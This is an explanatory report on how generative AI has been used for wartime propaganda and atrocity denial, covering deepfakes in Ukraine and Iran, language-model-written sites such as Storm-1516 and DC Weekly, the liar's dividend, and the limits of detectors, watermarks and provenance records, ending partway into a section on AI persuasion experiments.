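On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on a Ukrainian news site. The fake Zelensky said he had resigned and told his soldiers to lay down their arms. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), by an American research group, calls the deepfake poorly made. In June 2023, Russian radio and television stations near the Ukrainian border broadcast a fake address by Putin declaring martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin blamed hackers, and nobody has publicly established who they were.

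By August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram were circulating deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Many viewers of these channels presumably already wanted Ukraine to give up, and the count doesn't separate out Ukrainian soldiers or voters.

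Other videos show invented soldiers who despair in trenches full of bodies, denounce their commanders, or say that abandoning their posts is the only way out. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation announced that researchers had identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos of this kind, according to *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, published by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform. The research came from Sensity AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, and its finding was narrower. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Sensity found more than 1,000 similar videos and identified a core set of 60 as manipulated by AI. The number of synthetic videos may still turn out to be more than 1,000.

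Sensity AI's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* sorts the videos by intended audience. Those for Ukrainian troops show encirclements and contemptuous officers, and present surrender as sensible. Those for Ukrainian civilians imitate ordinary people's testimony and blame the state for their suffering. Those for Western viewers show exhausted or underage recruits, to suggest that further aid is pointless or wrong. Anonymous accounts usually post a clip first on TikTok or Telegram. If it attracts attention, others copy it to larger platforms, where pro-Russian bloggers and websites pick it up.

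The categories describe what the makers seem to want, but Sensity did not measure whether the videos had those effects. The company argues that the videos can work without going viral and without most viewers believing them, because repetition wears people down. That may be right, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim if the videos need neither views nor belief to work.

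### How an influence campaign generates text

Written propaganda takes fewer resources to produce than video and leaves different traces. The most detailed study of it, *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), examines Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign that publishes invented and slanted stories on websites made to look like news outlets. The study compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites with 2,385 articles by human journalists, all published between December 2024 and December 2025. The research team included staff of the newspaper *Ouest-France*, which the campaign had impersonated.

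The operators instructed a language model to rewrite existing articles and published the results without checking them carefully, so some articles still contained remarks about the instructions. Icard and colleagues used another language model to look for such leaks and found them in 238 articles (9% of the total) on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these articles, 81 contained text giving the model an identity, typically that of an expert with more than 30 years of experience; 42 contained stray English; and 115 contained comments on the task.

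The most revealing leak is a checklist, left at the end of an article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, of how the model had handled ten instructions. These included rewriting the source in French, keeping the essence but changing the wording, mentioning no other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron, Zelensky and the Ukrainian military leadership, and writing positively about Putin. Another instruction concerned France's economic problems. According to the checklist, the source did not mention the French economy, so the model had added some criticism of global economic systems instead. Another article turned a report on thefts of expensive bicycles into a complaint that Macron's government had ignored them.

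The rest of the collection fits these instructions. About 11% of sentences in the propaganda contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the ordinary press, as expected if the model was instructed to remove references to other media. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the press. Human propagandists also quote little and repeat themselves, as the researchers acknowledge, so these differences would be weak evidence without the leaks, which are hard to explain unless a model wrote the text.

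Working out which model wrote the propaganda is harder. Insikt Group, the research arm of an American security company, had attributed it to the Llama 3 family, which the American company Meta released for anyone to download. Language models asked to rewrite a text tend to change it less if a machine wrote it than if a human did, so Icard and colleagues tested the attribution by having seven models rewrite both collections. If Llama had written the propaganda, Llama models should have made fewer changes to it than to the journalism.

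All three suspected Llama models behaved as predicted. So did two of the four unsuspected models, both from the French Mistral family or based on it, and one of these gave the strongest result. Of the remaining two, one showed no clear difference and the other showed the opposite pattern. If the campaign didn't use Mistral models, the test gave a positive result for half of the models that weren't used, and its likelihood ratio is only about 2. If the campaign did use them, the original attribution was incomplete. In either case, the operators probably used models that they could run on their own computers, where no AI company could see what they were doing or ban them.

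### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. Its most successful story falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the claim, including members of the US Congress.

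In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the site to measure what AI adds. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets nearly word for word. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, and one article that day included a notice naming the model. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from the months before and after the change.

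Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even when the researchers excluded a slow period just before the switch. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, because the model could give any article the desired slant and the operators no longer had to find sources that already had it. Leaked notes include a promise of a "cynical tone" about the US government and NATO. The model also scored incoming stories for importance, presumably to help the operators choose among them.

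The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both kinds moved readers towards the article's position. The AI versions were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The operators therefore got more articles without a measurable loss of quality. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site in the same week. They also didn't measure how many people read the articles.

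Most of these articles served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that the lies that mattered, such as a story about yachts, would seem to come from a respectable source. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how much the site deceived people.

### Operations by Israel, Iran, China, the United States and Ukraine

Israel is the likely source of one of the clearest cases of AI fakery during an attack. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. The strikes began at 11:17 local time, and at about 12:05, while they were still going on, an account on X posted an AI-generated video of the attack, according to the AI Incident Database. Related accounts urged Iranians to free the prisoners. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab,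 traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake profiles that called on Iranians to revolt. It concluded that an Israeli government body or a contractor working closely with it most likely ran the network.

This is an assessment and has not been proven. The timing of the video alone is not proof, because anyone following the news could have generated a short clip in 48 minutes, but the network's activity also partly followed the Israeli military campaign. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the study, also worked on the DC Weekly paper, so a bias against Russia or Israel would not easily explain both findings. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Israeli newspapers had separately found Israeli-funded campaigns that used fake Persian-speaking personas to promote Reza Pahlavi, son of Iran's last shah. Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI banned accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli firm that was generating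 comments about the war in Gaza.

Iran has used generated images more openly. During the June 2025 war, its state broadcaster Press TV published a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv and quickly deleted it, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran spread AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels and used fake accounts to promote its messages, according to Tuquero (2026) of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact.

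The largest figures for that campaign come from Cyabra (2026), a company that sells disinformation detection and is based in Israel, one of the warring countries. It counted more than 37,000 items promoting Iran's version of the war in the first week and classed 19% of the accounts involved as fake. These items were not necessarily false. Cyabra's totals across two waves add up to about 145 million views, but it attributed only about 18 million "potential views" in the first week to content from fake accounts. Many of the other views may have gone to posts by real people who sympathised with Iran.

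China is not fighting a war, but it runs some of the largest known influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. These reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user also asked for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help.

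The best public evidence of American use of generated media predates the current generation of AI. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, that promoted American interests and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military. Most of its posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares. In 2024 the news site The Intercept published a procurement document in which American special forces sought technology for creating convincing online personas, though the document does not show that they went on to use any.

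Most of Ukraine's known fabrications did not need AI. In 2022 its official accounts celebrated the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fighter ace who the Ukrainian air force later admitted was a myth, and one popular clip said to show him came from a flight simulator. Ukraine's foreign ministry has used an AI-generated spokeswoman since 2024, but labels her as artificial. No covert AI campaign by Ukraine has been documented, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one, because most of the organisations that publish research on such campaigns are in allied countries and concentrate on Russia, China and Iran.

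### What AI companies' reports say about reach

OpenAI can see what its users ask for and search for the results online, so in one Russian case it could trace a batch of text from the prompt to its audience. Someone connected to Rybar, a pro-war Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven short posts from one prompt, and six different accounts on X published six of them. According to OpenAI, a post from an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while a post from an account with 827 followers received 57. Because both posts came from the same prompt, the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts.

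OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. Rybar's operation reached the top of category three, meaning it spread to several communities on several platforms. A Russian operation aimed at Africa achieved little on social media but reached the low end of category four because it placed articles in established news outlets. The articles appeared under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from Bergen, but OpenAI could not confirm that he exists.

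OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, that ranked countries by their "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The campaign used ChatGPT only to write posts promoting the site, and most of these drew few views. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that did even worse, drawing little or no response and a rating of only category one.

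OpenAI's reports may be biased and incomplete. The company sells language models, so it benefits if they turn out not to be the decisive factor. One of the Chinese campaigns was also connected to accounts attacking OpenAI. The company says its purpose is to counter "authoritarian regimes", so its reports are unlikely to cover operations by the United States or its allies. OpenAI also can't see operators who run downloaded models, as Storm-1516 apparently did. Public reporting from other sources may be shrinking too, since three American government agencies have cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign campaigns with companies, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

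### Has AI made wartime deception much worse?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Their main argument was that more false content would change little, because there was already far more than anyone could read and most people paid little attention to it. Those who did seek it out were usually people whose politics it suited, and they already had plenty. They also argued that better fakes would not help propagandists much, since propagandists could already make convincing ones and often found that crude ones were enough. Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion about AI in elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

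Much of the wartime evidence supports them. AI has clearly increased output. Besides DC Weekly, a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload produced 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with AI tools, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. But the Rybar posts show that output is a poor predictor of views. Graphika found that all nine of the established campaigns it examined, some of them state-linked, had adopted AI and often used it badly, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with people who make and counter such material in Taiwan and India, and found that efficiency was a larger benefit than deceptive deepfakes.

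Officials with an audience can also still spread lies easily without AI. In March 2026 Ali Larijani, a senior Iranian security official, claimed in a post on X that the war had already killed over 500 US soldiers. Accounts close to the government widely repeated the claim, which the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh called a great exaggeration.

Some AI videos reach large audiences. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, counted 557,000 views for one that appeared on TikTok in May 2026. View counts don't measure belief, since people also watch clips by accident, out of curiosity, or to laugh at them. For these cases, only the DC Weekly study measured whether the material changed what people thought, and it found AI propaganda about as persuasive as earlier propaganda made without AI. Laboratory studies have tested AI persuasion separately, but nobody has shown that AI has helped the propaganda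 published by warring states change more minds.

The argument from demand is weaker when many people want pictures of an event and almost none exist, a situation that peacetime research rarely covers. While a prison is being bombed, for example, the first video may get attention that it could never get on an ordinary day. How long this lasts depends on how quickly genuine footage arrives, and a government can delay that by shutting down the internet.

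The flag videos are the other exception, because a unit that fakes an advance may need to convince only a few people. A regiment commander succeeds if his general accepts the video, even if Russian bloggers ridicule it. This still depends on demand, since Putin's insistence on victories gives each officer a reason to pass the claim upwards. AI has made that demand easier to meet, and soldiers may then receive orders to advance from a village their army never took.

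## Can real evidence of war still be established when anything may be fake?

Convincing fakes give people a reason to reject genuine pictures too. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. The photograph was genuine, but Iranians abroad who opposed the government soon posted that AI had made it.

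### Who gained from doubt in Minab, Gaza and Tehran

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) attributes the strike to the United States. Doubt about the graves suited the American and Israeli governments, which denied killing civilians. It also suited Iranians who didn't want their government to win sympathy. The Iranian state, which had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, was harmed by the same tactic.

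In India, after a spokeswoman for the opposition Congress party shared the photograph, a lawyer who supports the governing party replied that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. The reply drew more than 600,000 views. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, searched for earlier copies of the picture, traced it to Araghchi's post, and matched the burial site to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. The photograph could not have been both AI-generated and an old picture of Indonesia, but either claim gave people a reason to ignore it. The German broadcaster DW reported that others said genuine video of the school came from Peshawar in Pakistan.

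Some of the distrust was reasonable. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists in exile, asked three days after the strike why state news agencies had used AI-generated images to report it. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Google's software identified as AI-made, according to *AI on the frontlines* from the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. A fake burial scene spread alongside the genuine photograph. The account that posted the earliest copy found by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had said it was AI-generated, but people who shared it later presented it as real. Each exposed fake made it easier to dismiss genuine pictures from Minab, where children had in fact been killed.

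Saeed Ismail, who was displaced from northern Gaza at 22, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky accounts said he was an AI creation. They pointed to the garbled English words embroidered on his blanket. This was poor evidence, because garbled text appears both in AI-generated images and on real textiles that use English as decoration. Ismail, who had no government backing, spent hours insisting that he existed. His accusers gained little except an excuse not to donate. Israel benefits when people disbelieve witnesses from Gaza, but that is no reason to think it had any part in this accusation.

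During the war of June 2025, doubt put people in physical danger. After decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing or inflating the civilian death toll. Their disbelief helped the countries doing the bombing. Many also distrusted the evacuation notices Israel sent to residents of Tehran. Some notices described the area vaguely or wrongly, and others arrived at night during an internet blackout. AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time. Israel could cite its warnings as evidence of care whether or not anyone believed them. For residents, ignoring a true warning could be fatal, a far worse mistake than losing a night's sleep by fleeing from a false one.

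### The liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from a 2019 article by the American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, and refers to what a wrongdoer gains by calling genuine evidence fake. According to Dashti's (2026) summary of their argument in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court*, people confronted with authentic evidence can benefit from public knowledge that convincing deepfakes exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the more common people believe fabrication is, the more credible such a denial becomes. Warnings about deepfakes could therefore increase the liar's dividend even in a country with hardly any deepfakes.

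Someone other than the wrongdoer can make the denial. In the Minab case, opposition accounts and an Indian lawyer made it, and the governments that had bombed Iran benefited. The denial doesn't depend on AI either. In 2017, when few people had heard of deepfakes, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days."

### How well do false denials work?

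Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such denials on 15,287 American adults in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Most participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, and the rest watched a video of it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician. Others read an invented reply that called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's enemies. The researchers then asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

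Both replies raised support for the politician when the reports were written. Across the four experiments, stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming enemies raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the rival party became less opposed.

Only one of the four comparisons involving video showed a gain in support. Blaming enemies raised it by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. The researchers suggest that people find video harder to disbelieve, but they also note that the comparison with text is flawed because the reply to a video alleged a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than denying a written story. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes also fell, from 22% in the first experiment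 to 8% by November 2022.

The results also cast some doubt on how much deepfakes add to ordinary lying. In the experiment that compared different replies, a claim of misinformation won the politician more support than an apology, but not significantly more than a simple denial. Claims of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. When the researchers asked most directly, these claims reduced belief that the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%, but the earlier experiments had found no clear drop. Some participants may have rewarded the politician for fighting back while still thinking the story was true.

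A later experiment found a clear benefit from falsely dismissing a real video as a deepfake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring through a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

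That gap probably overstates the lie's effect, because an apology confirms the offence and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. In the researchers' own analysis, viewers' suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gain. Still, seeing a genuine recording did not protect viewers from a false account of it.

Neither set of experiments involved a war, and in Sudan's civil war a similar denial failed. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a damaging but authentic recording of himself as AI-made. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4% distrusted him. Many commenters thought AI could not yet produce the recording's overlapping voices and inside jokes, and others cited his reputation.

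Mohamed also studied the most-liked comments on a fake recording of the Sudanese army's commander, which an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024. About 82% expressed distrust, but mostly of the presenter or his account of events. Only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. These commenters were right to distrust the recording, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine one from the presenter. The comments don't represent the Sudanese public as a whole, but they suggest that people judge a recording largely by who gains from it.

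### Looking for flaws

People who want to check whether a picture or video is real often begin by looking for details that seem wrong, with only the recording itself to go on. When a picture of a funeral for the Minab schoolgirls went viral, Dawn noticed that the framed photographs beside two of the bodies were identical and that skin blended into fabric. The EBU cites a fake video of a missile hitting Dubai's tallest tower in which the smoke and debris looked like a cartoon.

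This method can pass fakes as genuine and reject genuine images as fake. Several news organisations, including the *New York Times*, at first reported the fake video of Israel's attack on Evin Prison as real, according to Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon. Saeed Ismail's blanket had a visible "flaw" but was genuine. As image generators improve, fewer fakes contain visible mistakes, so the absence of mistakes becomes weaker evidence that a picture is real. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, concluded from the June 2025 war that AI deception was improving faster than analysts' ability to detect it.

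### Automated detectors

An automated detector analyzes a file's pixels or sound and scores how synthetic it seems. Someone then has to choose the score above which the tool flags a file as fake. Researchers often rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

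Deepfake detectors are much less accurate outside the collections that their developers use for training and testing. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory collection fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. Many of the standard collections contain fakes made by methods more than three years old. Social media users also add subtitles, stickers and skin-smoothing filters, which can cover or blur the traces used for detection.

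Commercial deepfake detectors have done better than free ones. On a collection of deepfakes that circulated online in 2024, three open-source detectors were right 61% to 69% of the time and the best commercial product 82%, according to Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*. They raised the accuracy of one simple free method to 81% by adjusting its settings. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found that some government-developed detectors did no better than a dummy program.

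Confirming that a photograph is real may be harder than detecting a fake. A modern phone merges several exposures and uses neural networks to remove noise, so its pictures share some traits with generated ones. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested 12 detectors on recent AI images and on 9,115 real phone photographs. The best AUROC on the AI images was 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. With thresholds set on that recent material, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the real photographs as fake. Most of those photographs came from phones made before 2018, which process images relatively little, so the results for current phones could be worse.

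The tests did not use war footage, which is often dark and shaky and may pass through several messaging apps that compress it before an investigator sees it. Compression can remove the traces of a fake or make a detector flag a genuine clip.

### Why a flag can be wrong most of the time

Even a good detector can mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, and an archive holds 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. The detector flags 90 of the fakes and 45 of the 900 genuine clips, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong.

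Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 clips are fake. The same detector flags 9 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 genuine clips, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. In both archives, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18 (the likelihood ratio, 90% ÷ 5%), but those odds start at 1 to 9 in the first archive and 1 to 99 in the second.

Real detectors can be far weaker than this. Von Stryk and Keuper tested 12 on their recent material, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

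| Detector | Share of clips that are fake | Flags that are wrong | Fakes among the clips it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 10% | 33% | 1.2% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1% | 85% | 0.1% |
| Catches 13.5%, wrongly flags 5% | 10% | 77% | 9.2% |
| Catches 13.5%, wrongly flags 5% | 1% | 97% | 0.9% |

An investigator learns almost nothing when a clip passes the weaker detector, because 9.2% of the clips that pass are fake, compared with 10% of all the clips tested.

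Nobody knows what share of wartime clips are fake, and the share depends on how the clips were collected. It may be high among viral videos of a sudden attack and very low among files that a human rights group received directly from witnesses. *VendorBench-100* (2026) warns that a single accuracy figure hides these differences. If 1% of the witness files were fake, a program that called every file genuine would be 99% accurate without detecting any fakes.

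Someone who wants to discredit a genuine video can also keep trying detectors until one flags it as fake. If 12 tools each had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would flag a genuine clip. Real tools share some of their errors, which lowers the chance, but many have higher false-alarm rates.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the company that makes the generator adds it on purpose. Google's version, SynthID, adds a pattern to the image that Google's software can detect but people can't see. A camera would hardly ever produce this pattern by accident, so finding it is much stronger evidence than a detector's score.

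SynthID exposed the Iranian embassy's schoolbag picture. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that it later identified a viral image of an Iranian footballer holding up a pink backpack in memory of the Minab victims as made with OpenAI's tools. But genuine photographs show that Iran's players did hold up schoolbags at a match in March. The watermark showed how the viral image was made, but not whether such a tribute took place.

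An image with an AI watermark may still show something real. Google told Full Fact that the mark means AI generated or modified an image, and that the company could not confirm how or to what degree. A genuine photograph sharpened with an AI tool could carry the same mark as a complete invention. A propagandist could exploit this by running an enemy's genuine evidence through an AI editor and circulating the marked copy.

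A missing watermark is much less informative. Some generators don't add one, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave it out. The operators of Storm-1516 probably could have done this with their text. People who make serious fakes are the most likely to remove or avoid watermarks.

### Signed records and the people who make them

Another approach is to mark genuine material with a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it was edited. A camera that supports the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Editing software can add signed entries, and other programs can check the signatures and show the file's history. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity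 (C2PA).

According to Dashti, a valid record cannot prove that the event happened as the picture suggests, that the device was trustworthy, or that the clip shows the whole context. A soldier could film a staged surrender, or a screen playing a deepfake, and the camera would sign the result. Messaging apps may also strip the record from a file.

A missing camera record is stronger evidence that a clip is fake when more honest people use the system. Suppose fakes never carry a valid record. If only 2% of genuine clips from a war carry one, a fake clip is 100 ÷ 98, or about 1.02, times as likely to lack a record as a genuine clip, which in practice proves nothing. If 90% of genuine clips carried one, the ratio would rise to 10, and a missing record would be a real warning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the resulting loss of credibility for unsigned recordings as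 a penalty for not signing.

Some people in a war have good reasons not to sign their footage. A woman in an occupied town might film from her window as soldiers shoot prisoners, and want the world to see the video without the soldiers finding out who took it. The C2PA standard doesn't require her name, but a signed record may contain the time, the location and details of the device. Soldiers who know the time and place may only need to find the one flat that overlooks the street to identify her.

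Ordinary phone data already creates this risk. Von Stryk and Keuper collected 935,399 phone photographs with camera data from the public web, and 41% of them included the coordinates where they were taken. The woman can delete such data before she posts the video, but that leaves an unsigned file that the soldiers' government can call a deepfake. She could also give the signed original to an investigator and publish only a stripped copy. That protects her if the investigator can keep the original secret, but the public then has to trust the investigator that the video is real.

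### What the EU now requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market from that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Companies that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

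Since 2 August the Act has also required people and organisations to clearly label the deepfakes they publish, along with some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June that sets out practical steps for both duties. Digital Watch's *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the March 2026 draft combined metadata with watermarks. Metadata can hold more detail than watermarks but is easier to remove, so each partly makes up for the other's weakness.

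The July amendment to the Act postponed other duties but kept the August date for Article 50, according to Cobalt (2026), another law firm. The article's marking rules should catch careless propagandists who use mainstream products, as the Iranian embassy in Austria apparently did. They will do little to stop a Russian unit using a downloaded model, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. If people come to expect a mark on all synthetic content, they may also trust an unmarked fake more than they do today.

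### Checking a recording against the world

Open-source investigation, the method behind the maps of the front in Ukraine, relies less on the recording itself than on confirmation that doesn't depend on the person who posted it. Investigators check the recording against satellite images, weather records and other people's footage.

Journalists from several European broadcasters worked together to locate the school in Minab. Satellite images placed it near two Revolutionary Guards buildings, which the journalists identified from Farsi signs. Eyewitness videos matched the area. Full Fact reported that satellite images also showed multiple strikes and burn marks around the school. To fake this evidence, a forger would have had to fabricate the videos and also alter the images that satellite companies sell.

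Shadows can help to fix the time. If a three-metre pole casts a three-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. In general,

tangent of the sun's height in degrees = height of the object ÷ length of its shadow

For a known place and date, the sun usually reaches a given height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. The method fails at night or under cloud. If the date is unknown, more than one answer fits, because the sun follows nearly the same path on two days of the year.

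Investigators can use the same techniques to disprove excuses. Some people claimed that one of Iran's own rockets had hit the school, but the footage they offered as proof came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away, according to New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School*. Others argued that the building would have been empty because the strike came on a Saturday, but EBU pointed out that Saturday is a school day in Iran.

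How much a location match proves depends on which kind of fake the investigator suspects. Suppose a sceptic gives the graves photograph an even chance of being genuine. If it is genuine, the ground will almost certainly match the cemetery in Minab. If it is an old picture of Indonesia, the chance of a match is perhaps one in 50. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 50 and raises the probability that the photograph is genuine to 98%. But if the sceptic suspects that someone used AI to add graves to a real photograph of that cemetery, the ratio is about 1, because such a fake would match too. The faked videos of Russian flags passed geolocation for this reason.

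An investigator therefore needs evidence that the same forger could not have supplied. News outlets around the world printed the graves photograph, but Reuters credited its copy to an Iranian government office, so its publication did not independently confirm the graves. A satellite picture of the cemetery taken after the burial would do so, as would footage from a visitor with no ties to the government, though both may take time to arrive.

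The photograph shows graves in Minab, but not how many people died or whose weapon killed them. In the first week, EBU still described the origin of the attack as unknown. On 12 March, eight UN experts called for independent investigations of specific attacks, according to Amnesty International (2026), which did its own research on the strike.

### Denials in court

Courts have more time than newsrooms, and they can demand original files and question witnesses. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, has dealt with social media videos since at least 2017, when an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli cited them. Dashti warns that a defendant can now say "this could be fake" about almost any recording. Making that claim is easy, but answering it may require the original device, platform records and a forensic expert. A poor defendant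 faced with a real forgery can't afford the expert he needs to prove it is fake.

Dashti proposes a procedure for both cases. The side that offers a recording would first have to show where it came from and how it reached the court. An opponent who wanted closer scrutiny would have to give a specific reason, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or an unexplained gap in the file's history. The judges would then order checks in proportion to the problem and to the recording's importance. The accused would never have to prove that a recording was fake, because the court's founding treaty places the burden of proof on the prosecution.

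Under this proposal, a detector's score or a provenance record could support either side but not settle the matter. The lack of a signed record would not by itself rule out evidence that victims, witnesses or journalists collected with ordinary phones. If judges required a perfect history for every file, they would have to exclude much of the genuine evidence from a war.

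## How well does AI persuade, and is it accurate when it does?

Many beliefs about a war, such as who is to blame or whether to keep sending weapons, come from arguments rather than from videos of strikes that investigators can compare with satellite images. Language models can make such arguments in conversation, and researchers have measured how much they change people's minds. Nearly all of these experiments concern peacetime politics.

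### What a conversation with AI changes

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work for the British government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with statements about an issue, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to win them over to one side, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

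effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group

If the first group averages 58 at the end and the control group averages 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. Because this is an average, everyone in the first group may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

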